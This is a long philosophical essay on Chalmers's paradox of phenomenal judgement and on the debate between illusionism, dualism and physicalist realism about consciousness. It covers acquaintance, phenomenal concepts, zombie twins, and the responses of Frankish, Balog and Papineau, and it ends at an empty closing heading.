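Chalmers sorts phenomenal judgements by what they are about. A first-order judgement is about the thing a person experiences ("That's red!"). A second-order judgement is about the experience itself ("I'm having a red sensation now"). A third-order judgement is about experience in general, such as "Sensations are mysterious" or the judgement that consciousness does not exist.

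It isn't very troubling if experience plays no part in explaining why someone judges that a book is red, because the judgement is about the book, and eyes and brains detect books. It is much stranger if experience plays no part in explaining why people say they are having experiences. When a judgement is true and reliable, the fact it is about usually helps to explain why people make it. For example, we judge that there is water partly because there is water.

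Chalmers calls this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It comes from four claims:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts settle which phenomenal judgements people make.
3. The physical facts do not logically imply that anyone is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

If the physical world is closed and settles what we judge, our phenomenal judgements have a physical explanation. If the physical facts don't imply consciousness, that explanation neither includes nor implies it. Consciousness then seems irrelevant to our judgement that we are conscious, and it is hard to see how that judgement could be knowledge.

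Chalmers's zombie twin also discovers the paradox, and his chapter on it is word for word the same as Chalmers's. He laments the fate of his own zombie twin, who worries all the time about a consciousness he doesn't have, and he remains sure that he himself is conscious. He is mistaken, and in his world the eliminativists are right.

Chalmers credits two earlier writers with noticing the problem. In 1989 the physicist Avshalom Elitzur argued that because people talk about consciousness, it must act on the physical world, and that the laws of physics are incomplete. He also suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be false. In 1993 the psychologist Roger Shepard wrote that no physical analysis seems able to capture the quality of an experience, yet some such analysis should explain how a person came to type a sentence saying so. He suggested instead that we may have to accept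 both.

Elitzur escapes the paradox by denying causal closure, but Chalmers doesn't think this helps much. If the mind contained non-physical items that affected neurons, a theorist could explain a person's behaviour by describing those effects, without mentioning that the items feel like anything. Experience would then have effects but still be missing from the explanation.

Experience could be explanatorily irrelevant without being causally irrelevant. Some philosophers think that physics describes what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves, and suggest that they are experience, or something like it. On that view, experience helps to cause every movement of a pen. But a physicist could explain the movement by citing charges, without knowing or implying that there is anything felt about a charge. Chalmers leaves it open whether experience has effects, since he thinks it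 is explanatorily irrelevant either way.

Temperature and memory are not explanatorily idle, because the physical account already includes them. Chalmers does allow that experience has a kind of indirect relevance to behaviour, because on his view laws of nature connect pains with the brain processes that move hands.

### The case for eliminativism and Chalmers's answer

Chalmers also gave a reason to expect phenomenal judgements from any creature with a certain design. He imagined a machine that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. If asked how it knows that there is a red tricycle in front of it, the machine probably won't answer that sensors 78 to 84 are active, because access to such detail would only complicate its design. It will say that it sees the tricycle. If asked how it knows that the tricycle is red, it will say that it just looks red. For the machine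 it is a brute fact that red looks one way and blue another, and if it thinks about this for long enough it may start to wonder how electronic circuits could explain its experience. We could explain all of this without deciding whether the machine is conscious. Chalmers concluded that we should not be surprised by claims about consciousness, even though consciousness itself is surprising.

An eliminativist will say that once we know why people judge that they are conscious, perhaps nothing is left to explain and we can call consciousness a chimera. Chalmers develops this argument by comparing consciousness with gods. An atheist can explain belief in gods by people's insecurity about the cosmos, their need for a shared outlet for emotion, and the tendency of some systems of ideas to spread themselves. Some arguments for God are also faulty in ways that are not obvious, such as the argument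 from design, which a reasonable person could have found compelling before Darwin. The atheist can therefore explain both the order in nature and the popularity of theism, which removes much of theism's support. The eliminativist makes the same argument about consciousness. Chalmers wrote that if he were a reductionist, he would be one of this sort.

Chalmers rejects the argument because he thinks the analogy with gods and alien spacecraft fails. People posited God largely to explain other things, such as the orderliness of the world, and alien spacecraft to explain lights in the sky, markings on the ground and disappearances in the Bermuda Triangle. When something else explains these things equally well, we lose the reason to believe in gods or spacecraft. Nobody posited consciousness to explain behaviour. Chalmers calls it a "brute explanandum", meaning something that needs explaining in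 its own right, so it doesn't matter whether it also explains anything else. He says the eliminativist's solution satisfies us for about half a minute, until we smell a red rose and wonder why we experience it like this.

The eliminativist can extend the argument to this reply by explaining why Chalmers thinks that experience needs explaining. Chalmers recognises this and admits that his refusal to be moved may look like stubbornness, but he says that a theory has to explain whatever cries out for explanation. His zombie twin, who has no experience, writes the same thing. People would say that experience is a datum whether or not it was one, so their saying it can't show that it is. The reply works only if a person has some evidence of experience besides their disposition to say that they have it.

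People report their experiences without inferring them from anything, but that does not make the experiences data. Rorty's witch-doctors reported seeing demons without inferring them, and we would not treat the demons as data. Chalmers needs to show that having a pain differs from seeing a demon in a way that rules out error about whether the pain exists.

Part of Chalmers's case is that "seem" has two meanings. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued that a theory of experience has to explain why things seem to us as they do, and that his own does. Chalmers replied that saying things seem a certain way can mean that we experience them that way or that we are disposed to judge that they are that way. He argued that Dennett's theory explains our dispositions to judge, whereas a theory of experience has to explain the experiencing. Maung's *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and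 the Case Against Illusionism* (2023) gives an example of the judging sense. Someone who says it seems incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe is reporting a judgement, and not necessarily a feeling.

Maung also uses a comparison from the philosopher Charles Siewert to argue that there is more to experience than judgement. People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that first processes signals from the eyes. They can make correct judgements about objects in front of them but have no visual experience of those objects. A person with very blurry sight may be able to judge no more about an object than someone with blindsight can, but the object still has a visual appearance for that person. Maung concludes that the two people differ in experience, not in judgement.

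The comparison shows that judgements about objects aren't enough, but most illusionists would agree. People with blindsight say they don't see anything, while people with blurry sight say things look blurry. Their second-order judgements differ, and illusionists use those judgements to explain the appearance of experience. To challenge illusionism, one would need two people who make the same phenomenal judgements, only one of whom has experiences. The only such example is a person and their zombie twin, which is the case in dispute.

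Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, objects that accusing illusionists of denying the thing to be explained begs the question. He says that what needs explaining is "the thing we call 'conscious experience'", and that we should leave open whether it involves a real felt quality or the illusion of one. This is a fair way to describe the evidence when two people disagree about it. A realist can respond that a description acceptable to both sides may leave out some of what one of them knows. If a woman accused of burglary remembers being at home, the jury has only her testimony, and a burglar would have said the same. Her memory may still give her a reason the jury doesn't have to believe she is innocent. The illusionist will say that the realist is more like someone whose memory of being at home is false.

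### What the evidence is

Suppose someone thinks illusionism is four times as probable as realism before considering the evidence, perhaps because illusionism is simpler. The odds of realism are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. To take account of the evidence, they should multiply these odds by the probability of the evidence if realism is true, divided by its probability if illusionism is true.

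Suppose the evidence is that people make phenomenal judgements. If the same brain processes produce these judgements on both views, the judgements are equally probable on both. If that probability is 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, and any other probability above zero would give the same result. The odds therefore remain 1 to 4 and the probability of realism stays at 20 per cent, which illustrates strong idleness. A dualist who thinks that experience acts on the brain might say that the judgements are twice as probable if realism is true. The odds would then be 2 to 4, and the probability of realism would rise to about 33 per cent.

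Now suppose the evidence is the experience itself, for example that this person is feeling a pain, where feeling a pain means having a state with a felt quality. Illusionism implies that nobody ever has such a state, so this evidence has a probability of zero under illusionism. If it has a probability of 0.9 under realism, and the prior probabilities are 0.2 for realism and 0.8 for illusionism, the two views contribute 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0 = 0 to the total. The probability of realism therefore rises to 100 per cent, and it would do so even if it had started at one in a million.

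| What the person counts as evidence | Probability if realism is true | Probability if illusionism is true | Realism afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal judgements, produced by the same brain processes on both views | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Phenomenal judgements, partly produced by experience if realism is true | 0.9 | 0.45 | 33% |
| The experience itself | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |

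The realist and the illusionist can agree on every line of this table, but they disagree about which line describes their situation. The calculation can't settle this, because one has to decide what the evidence is before doing it. Someone who is undecided can't use the last line to make up their mind either. A person has the experience as evidence only if there are experiences, so they can't be more confident that they have this evidence than that realism is true. Someone who begins 20 per cent confident in realism can be at most 20 per cent confident that they have it.

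Chalmers agrees with the illusionist that if our immediate evidence left it open that we are zombies, we ought to conclude that we are, since that would make for a much simpler view of the world. He thinks there is a problem of consciousness only because our evidence rules out our being zombies. Other realists argue that they are more certain that they feel pain than they are of the premises of any argument against it. Chalmers still has to explain how an experience can be part of someone's evidence when it plays no part in producing their beliefs.

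### Knowing an experience by having it

Shoemaker assumed a causal theory of knowledge, on which nobody could know about experiences that don't affect their beliefs. A dualist could instead adopt reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In our world, laws of nature ensure that people who judge that they are having a visual experience are usually right, while zombies who make the same judgement are usually wrong. So our judgements would be justified and theirs would not, even if experience causes nothing.

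Chalmers rejects this defence because he thinks it makes our knowledge of experience too weak. A reliable connection might have failed, and someone relying on it alone could not rule that out. We are in this position with chairs, since it might seem to us that there is a chair when we are really brains in vats. But such scenarios always keep the person's experiences the same. Chalmers thinks this is because our experiences are part of how things seem to us, so there is no situation in which everything seems the same and we aren't conscious. The argument also applies to causal theories, since a causal link might have been missing too.

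This argument uses "seem" in the experiential sense. If things seemed the same to someone whenever they were disposed to make the same judgements, everything would seem the same to a zombie despite its lack of consciousness. Chalmers says that eliminativists will have disagreed with him before this point. He offers an account of how someone who already takes experience to be evidence can make sense of knowing about it.

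Chalmers holds that having an experience is enough to justify a belief about it. If a person believes they are having a red experience, that experience is itself their reason, and they would lose that reason if a green experience replaced it. Chalmers calls the relation between a person and their experience "acquaintance", a term Bertrand Russell used for direct awareness that doesn't depend on inference. Acquaintance comes before belief and provides evidence for it. Chalmers thinks nobody could have an experience without being acquainted with it, but that people can have an experience without knowing about it. We never form beliefs about many of our experiences, and a distracted person can form a false belief about an experience.

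Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, distinguishes an experience from a "cognitive state", the person's awareness of the experience and knowledge of what it is like. Many phenomenal realists hold, as Russell did, that this knowledge is knowledge by acquaintance. The distinction lets an illusionist accept the cognitive state, described by its role in thought, and deny that there is an experience for it to be about.

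Chalmers then considers several objections. One is that we would have formed the same belief without the experience. He answers that without the experience the person would have lacked the evidence, but this doesn't show that they lack it now. Another is that his zombie twin says the same thing. He replies that this shows at most that other people cannot be certain he is conscious, which we knew already. A third is that if a belief is in the brain, whatever justifies it must be there too. Chalmers replies that the question is whether the person is justified, and that according to property dualism there is more to a person than their brain.

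Chalmers adds that we can refer to a thing that has never affected us. The phrase "the largest star in the universe" picks out a star whether or not that star has ever affected us. But we understand this phrase because we have come across other stars. To explain how we refer to experience, he again relies on acquaintance, which is supposed to let us grasp experience without it affecting us.

Bayne, in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, disputes the claim that only acquaintance can make these judgements certain. Chalmers describes an early version of the argument in a note to a later paper. A person can be acquainted with an experience without being certain about it, for instance because they aren't paying attention. So certainty also depends on other conditions, and we cannot be certain that these are met. Chalmers replies that to be certain that I am in pain, I have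 to rule out cases in which I am not in pain, but not cases in which I am in pain and my belief falls short of certainty. This seems right, but it assumes that acquaintance can rule out the cases in which there is no pain, which an illusionist denies.

*Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance* points out that Moritz Schlick, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath had already argued fiercely, earlier in the history of analytic philosophy, about how the mere presence of an experience could justify a judgement. The paper adds that the question also arises for physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts.

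### Experience as a part of belief

In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) called the discussion in his book "at best suboptimal". He now centred his account on an idea the book had mentioned only briefly, that an experience can be part of a person's belief about it.

Chalmers uses Jackson's Mary, who has learned all about colour in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a tomato, she can think "this quality", which picks out whatever quality she is attending to, as pointing does. She can also form a concept of what the quality is like, which Chalmers writes as *R*. When she thinks that *this quality is R*, she has learned something. In the same way, a man whose friend promises to show him her favourite shape learns something when he sees that it is a circle, whereas "Her favourite shape is this shape" would have been true whatever she showed him.

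Suppose Inverted Mary is physically identical to Mary, but sees what we would call green when she looks at a tomato. When she leaves her room, she learns that tomatoes look like that, and she forms a concept, *G*, that differs from Mary's. The two women's brains are alike, so something else must explain why their beliefs differ. Chalmers proposes that it is the experience. When Mary attends to her experience, its quality becomes part of her concept, as if filling an open slot. He calls the result a direct phenomenal concept. Zombie Mary has no experience when she looks at the tomato, so nothing fills the slot, and he thinks her concept is probably empty.

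This gives Chalmers a new answer to Shoemaker, who had said that a state functionally identical to pain must produce the same beliefs that pain does. Chalmers denies that a zombie has our beliefs about experience. Its states produce the same words and actions as our beliefs but lack their content. Others object that experiences can't justify our beliefs if they don't cause them. Chalmers replies that being part of a belief is a closer connection than causing it, so if a cause can justify a belief, a part of it certainly can.

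He compares the justification with ordinary inference. When I infer one belief from another, the new belief is justified if its content fits the old one, if the old one caused it in the right way, and if the old one was justified. When Mary believes that her experience is *R*, the content of the belief matches the quality of the experience, the quality is part of the belief, and she is acquainted with the quality. Acquaintance takes the place of the prior justification that inference requires. Other beliefs about experience, including the belief that one is conscious, can then follow from beliefs of this kind.

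A direct phenomenal belief cannot be false, because the quality it is about also gives it its content. Chalmers says that this follows from the definition and that it applies to few of our beliefs. Someone who expects to touch something hot and briefly mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one is misapplying a concept they already had. People can also have something that only resembles a direct phenomenal belief. In his example, Nancy attends to a patch as though it had a single shade of red and doesn't notice that its left and right sides differ. Her attention doesn't settle on a shade, so she doesn't form a direct concept. People can therefore be wrong about whether they have a direct phenomenal belief, and Chalmers does not rest his account of justification on the infallibility of such beliefs.

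His account also avoids an argument that Wilfrid Sellars made in 1956 against treating experience as "given". Sellars said that some theorists of perception hold three claims that cannot all be true: sensing something red involves knowing that it is red, nobody has to learn to sense, and people do have to learn to know such facts. Chalmers gives up the first. A baby can sense red without any concept of red, and knowledge is possible only when a person attends to the experience and forms a belief. Later philosophers, including Donald Davidson and John McDowell, argued that an experience without concepts cannot support a belief by inference, and that merely causing a belief does not justify it. Chalmers replies that they overlooked the possibility that an experience is part of the belief.

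This makes property dualism more coherent than Shoemaker's argument had suggested. It doesn't give anyone who doubts realism a reason to accept realism, which Chalmers says at the start he is assuming. If experiences have no felt quality, then every slot is empty and nobody has ever had a direct phenomenal belief, though we would still sincerely report such beliefs, as Zombie Mary does.

### Whether acquaintance can reach speech and memory

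Frankish, in his 2016 essay on illusionism, accepts that acquaintance would make experience a datum, but objects that the datum would be "psychologically inert". To talk or think about our experiences, we have to represent them mentally, and any process that produces representations can go wrong. If acquaintance gives us certainty without any such process, that certainty can't extend to what we say, remember or believe. We could never communicate it to other people, or even to ourselves as thinking creatures.

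He illustrates this by imagining a creature that has felt qualities but no mental representations of them. Even if it were acquainted with the qualities, it couldn't think about them, report them, remember them or be moved by them. So whatever we can do with our own experiences must be due to our representations of them, and a creature with no felt qualities could have the same representations.

Chalmers's idea that experiences are parts of beliefs is the most direct reply to this in the case of belief. Frankish and Rey doubt that it works. Frankish asks why putting a feeling into a representation should make it represent the feeling, when putting iron filings into one would not make it represent iron. Rey says that some mechanism would have to read the quality and pass the result to the rest of the mind. That mechanism would need a way to represent the quality, and an illusionist could accept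 this representation without accepting the quality.

Chalmers thinks that a person who has an experience must also attend to it and carry out a mental act to form a concept of it. An epiphenomenalist then has to explain how attention could find a quality that has no effects on it. One could answer that attention selects a brain state, and that the laws of nature attach the quality to that state. This would explain why Mary's concept contains the quality of her red experience rather than that of another experience she is having at the same time. But Mary's brain would be the same if the laws attached a different quality to that state, or none.

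Maung defends the same sort of view, drawing on Brie Gertler's account of introspection. He distinguishes showing that a judgement is false from showing that it is unjustified. A man lost in a desert and desperate with thirst may convince himself that there is water ahead. If there happens to be water, his belief is true, but the water had nothing to do with his believing it. Maung thinks illusionists can show at most that our judgements about experience are unjustified in this way. He answers that an experience is embedded in a judgement about it, much as a quoted phrase is embedded in a sentence. This relation is not causal, because causes and effects are separate events. The experience can still explain why the judgement has its content. Without the experience, there would be no judgement with that content, so Maung thinks the judgement's truth is no longer a coincidence.

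This seems to answer the question about content. Maung has explained why a conscious person's belief is about a felt quality, but not why the person is in a state that leads them to say "I feel a pain", since the zombie is in a state with the same effects and no embedded quality. On Chalmers's 1996 definition, a phenomenal judgement is what remains of a belief once we subtract any felt quality, so embedding applies to the part he subtracted. Without experience, people would still have spoken and acted as they do, and later arguments from coincidence depend on this fact. Maung also concludes that illusionism is incoherent, because judging that one has an experience already involves having one. That follows only if judgements about experience embed experiences, which illusionists deny.

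Maung also argues that a newborn baby can be conscious without being able to make any judgement about its consciousness, so it can't be under the illusion of being conscious. This would be a problem for an illusionist who agreed that the baby has felt experiences. But an illusionist can say that the baby has sensations only in the sense of states that affect what it does, and that these states aren't felt and don't yet seem to the baby to be felt. Many people will find this hard to believe because they take babies to have feelings, which Maung's argument has to assume.

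Memory raises the question of how a belief about an experience can outlast the experience. When Mary returns to her room, she still knows roughly what red looks like, though less exactly than while she was looking at it. In 1996 Chalmers said that a causal chain between her earlier and later beliefs is enough for memory, provided that acquaintance justified the earlier belief. He was willing to say that we "pseudo-remember" experiences if anyone insists that true memory needs a causal link to the thing remembered. He is more cautious in the 2003 paper, where he admits that neither he nor anyone else has a good account of what makes a later concept inherit the justification of an earlier one. He suggests that the brain states that carry the concepts must be causally connected and that the contents must match, but that the experience itself needn't play a causal role. He compares this with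 views on which a word's meaning depends partly on events in the distant past. On those views, people can keep using the word with its old meaning although those events do nothing to connect one use with the next.

This comparison helps the epiphenomenalist less than it might seem to, because events in the distant past did help cause people to use the word, whereas an experience without effects never helped start the causal chain. The dualist has to say that the chain began with a belief that contained an experience, and that this justified the belief even though the brain state would have started the same chain without the experience.

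Chalmers does not claim that experience changes what people say. He notes that we can say very little about what red looks like, beyond comparing it with other colours and mentioning red things, and that we rely on other people having similar experiences. He thinks this fits well with the idea that the quality itself plays no direct role in controlling thought and speech. An illusionist will point out that people do say there is something they can't put into words, and that this too has a physical explanation. Chalmers agrees, but holds that an experience can make a difference to him even if it makes no difference to how his mind functions.

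Frankish therefore seems to be right that acquaintance can't inform speech, in the sense of changing which words a person produces. The dualist can accept this and keep the datum if they distinguish the evidence a person has from what their brain can use. But then the datum can't persuade anyone else, because other people have only the words. It also can't affect the person's own reasoning, if reasoning is something the brain does. Someone who considers the argument against consciousness, remembers that they are in pain and rejects the argument would have gone through the same steps without the pain. This is an objection to the dualist's reply unless the person has a reason for their conclusion that the steps alone don't show.

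Frankish describes a related difficulty, raised by Dennett, about how much acquaintance could tell us. In experiments on change blindness, people look at a picture whose colours change repeatedly, with a brief blank between versions, and they often fail to notice, although their eyes and brains register the change. If the felt colour also changed, their experience can change without their knowing it. If it changed only when they noticed, felt colour seems to depend on what they judge, which is close to what illusionists think. Chalmers can accept that the felt colour changed without their noticing, because he denies that acquaintance with an experience always brings a belief about it. The datum then supports knowledge only of what a person is attending to, and people could be mistaken about much of what they feel.

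Frankish also asks who is acquainted with the experience. When psychologists say that information is available to a person, they mean that brain systems can use it in thought and action. Acquaintance is not availability of this kind, so it seems to require a subject who exists apart from these systems. Chalmers accepts something like this when he says that a person consists of both physical and non-physical properties. Physicalists who believe in felt experience cannot say that, because they need the experience to be something in the brain that helps produce what the person says about it.

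## The physicalist's reply that experience is a brain process, 1990 to 2016

Physicalists who believe in felt experience reply to the charge that it does nothing by arguing that if a pain is a brain process, it does whatever that process does. Suppose, as in the usual example, that pain is the firing of C-fibres. The firing makes the person pull their hand from the flame, cry out and judge that they are in pain, so the pain has all these effects. This is compatible with causal closure, because the pain is one of the physical causes. The view also explains how people can know about their pains, since the pain helps to cause the belief, as Shoemaker thought it must.

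Physicalists must separately explain why experience seems mysterious. Smart had tried to show that reports of sensations leave open what sort of thing they describe, and other early physicalists held that a word like "pain" stands for whatever plays a certain causal role. Papineau explains that if every concept of a conscious state is a concept of a causal role, Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could have had all of these concepts before she left. Since about 1990 many physicalists have conceded that she does learn something when she leaves, and that we can conceive of zombies. They still think that pain is a brain process, and say it seems to be something more because of the way we think about it.

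### One process, two concepts

This idea goes back to Brian Loar's *Phenomenal States* (1990, revised in 1997). Loar began with recognitional concepts, which we use to pick something out as "one of those" without relying on any theory about it. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2006), Chalmers gives the example of a kind of cactus. A person can recognise the cactus on sight and also have a botanist's concept of it without realising that both concepts apply to the same kind of plant.

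People recognise a cactus through something else, such as the visual experience it causes. If they also recognised pains through some further property, Max Black's objection to Smart would return, because that property would need a place in the physical world too. Loar answered that when someone thinks about a pain by having it, the pain itself presents the pain to them, without any further property.

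This would explain why the gap never closes. People know heat by what it does, as Levine noted, but they don't recognise their own pain that way, so no account of what C-fibres do will match their concept of pain. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* points out that however much physical or functional information we receive, we can always intelligibly think that all of it might be true and this feeling still be absent or different. On this view, Mary gains a new concept when she sees the tomato, but it is a concept of a property she had already read about.

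Other philosophers compared phenomenal concepts with words like "now". Someone could know the complete history of the world and still not know what time it is now, but this doesn't show that "now" refers to something outside history. Chalmers answered that such ignorance depends on one's position. If I lose track of the time, someone looking at the whole of history from outside would not share my ignorance. But anyone who knows all the physical facts could still fail to know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato, whatever their position.

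Papineau's version, in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), is modelled on quotation. A sentence about the word "cat" contains that word, and Papineau suggested that a thought about an experience contains the experience in a loosely similar way. The thought has the form "That state: ___", and the experience fills the blank. This is close to Chalmers's idea that an experience can be part of a belief, but for Papineau the experience in the blank is a brain state.

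Katalin Balog has given the fullest defence of this approach. In *Illusionism's discontent*, her 2016 reply to Frankish, she claims that nobody can form a direct concept of an experience without having an instance of that experience, and that the concept refers to the experience partly for this reason. The second condition is needed because the concept of an atom, if it is a brain state, is made of atoms, but that isn't why it means "atom". Some thoughts about pain don't contain pain. For example, a patient who tells the dentist "I am not in pain" is using an indirect concept.

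Balog explains the explanatory gap by saying that phenomenal concepts are both direct and substantial. Someone who attends to their own giddiness grasps what it is like by being giddy. This gives them no information about the causes or effects of giddiness, so nothing they learn about the brain will tell them why it feels this way. Because the thought shares the felt character of the giddiness, the person seems to have insight into the nature of the feeling. But a person can have the feeling without finding out what it is made of.

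Frankish objected that Balog's account explains at best why we think experiences could be non-physical, not how they could be physical. We might have concepts of beliefs that each contained the belief it was about, and still feel no resistance to the idea that a belief is a brain state. He added that, on Balog's account, experiences have their felt character before anyone forms a concept of them. If we are already aware of that character, the puzzle can't come from the concept. This seems a good objection to the claim that containment alone produces the mystery. It must also matter what the concept contains, and if the physicalist says it matters because the contained state is a feeling, the explanation relies on the thing that was mysterious.

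### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers had already put a general form of this difficulty to everyone who uses phenomenal concepts in defence of physicalism. Each of these accounts gives our concepts some key feature, such as containing the state they refer to. For the defence to work, people must have this feature, it must explain our situation with regard to consciousness, and it must have a physical explanation. By our "situation" Chalmers means which of our beliefs about consciousness are true, which are justified, and which amount to substantial knowledge. He asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks the feature, and argues as follows:

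1. If we can, the physical facts don't make it intelligible that people have the feature. There is a new explanatory gap, just like the one the feature was supposed to explain.
2. If we can't, a zombie would have the feature too.
3. But zombies are not in our situation with regard to consciousness.
4. So if zombies would have the feature, it can't explain our situation.

Chalmers assumes only that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible, and the physicalists he is arguing with accept that assumption. He also lets the physicalists describe the feature without mentioning experience, so its definition does not rule out zombies having it.

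The argument depends mostly on step 3. Balog had suggested in 1999 that when a zombie says it is conscious, it says something true, because its word refers to one of its brain states. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that no functional analysis captures. He thinks the zombie who denies it would be right, whereas a person who denied it in our world would be wrong. He also considers Mary's zombie twin. When she leaves the room, she gains the ability to sort red things and may learn that she is "in this state now", but he thinks she learns nothing that corresponds to what Mary learns about seeing red.

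Papineau replied that zombies might be "schmonscious", meaning they have states that are not conscious but play the same part in their lives that conscious states play in ours. A zombie would then know about its own states just as we know about ours. Chalmers answered that when we conceive of a zombie, we conceive of a creature whose inner life is much poorer than ours, not one whose inner life is equally rich but of a different kind.

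Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, disputes step 2. A true belief that one is in pain depends on a pain that justifies it, so zombies can't have such beliefs and therefore differ from us psychologically. If the key feature requires all of our mental states, zombies lack it, and we can't use them to test what it explains. But this seems to lead back to step 1, because if a physical duplicate could conceivably lack the feature, physics doesn't make it intelligible that we have it. Murillo-Lara accepts this gap and borrows Elpidorou's (2013) reply that physicalists promised only to account for the explanatory gap in a way compatible with physicalism, not to close it.

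Balog (2023) answers in the same spirit in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, arguing that the dilemma is ambiguous because we can describe the key feature in two ways. We can say that a concept contains a feeling, or we can describe the same fact in the language of neuroscience, as one brain state containing another. The first description explains why we are puzzled, but we can't derive it from physics. We can derive the second from physics, but it doesn't explain the puzzle, which is about feelings. Balog thinks neither result harms physicalism, since a physicalist already accepts that we can't derive truths about feelings from physics. Others had made a similar charge of equivocation earlier, and Malatesti (2011), in *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts*, defended Chalmers against it.

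Chalmers had anticipated this response and called it the most reasonable one for these physicalists to make. But he argued that it leaves their account of phenomenal concepts with no force against dualism. Someone who already has grounds for physicalism can use the account to fill in the details, but a dualist will see the new gap as one more reason to reject physicalism. Balog calls the result a stalemate. Chalmers assumes that an explanatory gap of this kind reveals a gap in the world, Balog assumes that it doesn't, and each can account for everything else from that starting assumption.

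Chalmers seems to be right that nobody has explained the explanatory gap in physical terms, and Balog seems to be right that physicalism could be true without such an explanation. The physicalist realist therefore needs some other reason to think that experiences are brain processes. One reason is that experiences affect what people do, and only physical events can do that if the physical world is causally closed. Epiphenomenalists reject this argument because they deny that experiences have such effects, and eliminativists because they deny that experiences exist.

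### Whether experience would still be idle

Chalmers's 1996 argument that experience is explanatorily idle requires only that zombies be conceivable, not that they be possible. He therefore thought that experience would be idle even if the brain process could not occur without it in any possible world.

This depends on whether something must be conceptually linked to an explanation to be part of it. Suppose a coroner explains a death by the arsenic in the victim's blood, but knows nothing about the white powder in a tin in the victim's kitchen. If the powder was arsenic and the victim ate it, the powder killed him, and the coroner has explained the death by citing the powder under another name.

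Chalmers can answer that someone who knew enough physical facts about the kitchen could work out that the powder was arsenic, while no number of physical facts would let them work out that a brain process is a pain. He and Jackson argued in 2001 that ordinary explanations, including the explanation of water by H2O, always allow such a derivation. Ned Block, Robert Stalnaker, Levine and others deny this. If they are right, the missing derivation does not set experience apart from water. Even if Chalmers is right and experience is a special case, Papineau points out that the reason Chalmers has always given is that we think of genes and memory in terms of what they do but don't think of experiences that way. A physicalist who attributes the mystery to our concepts would expect this difference.

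A thing can be idle because it contributes nothing to what happens, or because it contributes under a name that we can't connect with the one in our explanation. Simplicity gives us a reason to discard the first kind of thing but not the second, since removing the experience would mean removing the brain process. In *Disillusioned*, her 2020 reply to Chalmers, Balog writes, "Explanation is a concept-dependent affair." She regards it as trivial that a complete neural account of why people say they are conscious would not contain the word "consciousness", because the account may be describing consciousness in neural terms.

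Balog also argues that if we describe our judgements about consciousness in everyday language, we can't explain them without mentioning consciousness. She imagines someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones. Even if this person says only "I don't want this carnation in my house", without naming a colour, we can't explain the remark by features that pink carnations share. She makes the same point by imagining yogis who can directly recognise some of their own brain states, although these states have no feel. If we describe their concepts without mentioning feeling, they seem to match our phenomenal concepts, yet the yogis find nothing mysterious about the states. She concludes that an explanation of our puzzlement has to mention feeling, which the yogis' states lack.

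This last step is less secure. If yogis and ordinary people describe their states differently, and physical causes are sufficient for speech, then some physical difference between them is responsible. Balog can say that this difference is the presence of feeling. An illusionist can cite the same physical difference and say that it makes people represent their states as felt when they are not. Both would have the same explanation of the reports, and the identity theory would show only that if the brain process is a feeling, the feeling isn't idle. Calling the brain process a feeling is justified if it is enough like what we mean by the word. Otherwise, the physicalist realist is like someone who learns that germs cause pneumonia and concludes that Rorty's tribe was right about demons because demons are germs.

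### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Keith Frankish has pressed this objection by distinguishing three concepts of qualia, which he named after soft drinks. Classic qualia are qualities of experience that really are ineffable, intrinsic and private. Most physicalists reject these but believe in what he calls diet qualia, which are felt qualities without those features. Zero qualia are whatever makes us judge that we have classic qualia, and have nothing felt about them. In the blog post *Qualia*, Frankish (2007) wrote that he understood what classic and zero qualia are but not what diet qualia are, and suspected that the concept of diet qualia has no content of its own. He argued that physicalists and their opponents should therefore be disputing what needs explaining, but that the idea of diet qualia makes them think they agree about this and disagree only about the explanation.

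His 2016 essay on illusionism restates the objection in different terms. Weak illusionists hold that experiences have felt qualities, which are physical, and that introspection misleads us only by making these qualities seem ineffable, intrinsic or private. Strong illusionists hold that the felt qualities are an illusion, which is what "illusionism" usually means. A quasi-phenomenal property is a physical property that is not a felt quality but that introspection represents as one. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically makes introspection represent an experience as having felt redness.

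Weak illusionists hold that the felt redness of an experience is a physical property of the brain that introspection misrepresents. Frankish asks what makes this property a felt quality. If it counts as one only because it makes us represent it as one, it is a quasi-phenomenal property, and strong illusionists believe in those too. Calling it a felt quality would then be like saying that psychokinesis is real because people can create the illusion of moving objects with their minds. If the property really is private, intrinsic and ineffable, it doesn't seem to be physical. Weak illusionists need a notion between these two, and Frankish doubts that there is one. If there isn't, the only options are strong illusionism and what he calls radical realism, which includes dualism and other views that call for a major change in our picture of the world.

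Balog dislikes the label "weak illusionism". Such a physicalist calls only dualism an illusion, so she compares the label to calling someone who thinks free will is compatible with determinism an illusionist about free will. Her complaint about the name is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia, who isn't a physicalist, agrees with Frankish that there is "no stable middle ground". He thinks our phenomenal concepts present experiences as having a subjective, qualitative nature that no physical property could have, so if these concepts refer to brain states, they must misrepresent those states completely.

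Frankish asks what phenomenal residue is left once privacy, intrinsicality and ineffability are taken away. *Phenomenal properties*, an essay on the dispute, replies that we can still describe an experience as reddish, even if it turns out to consist of neural activity. Frankish would ask whether "reddish" describes the experience or only how introspection represents it. But his objection relies on the physicalist's failure to define the residue, and people often can't define what they can recognise.

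### Definition by example

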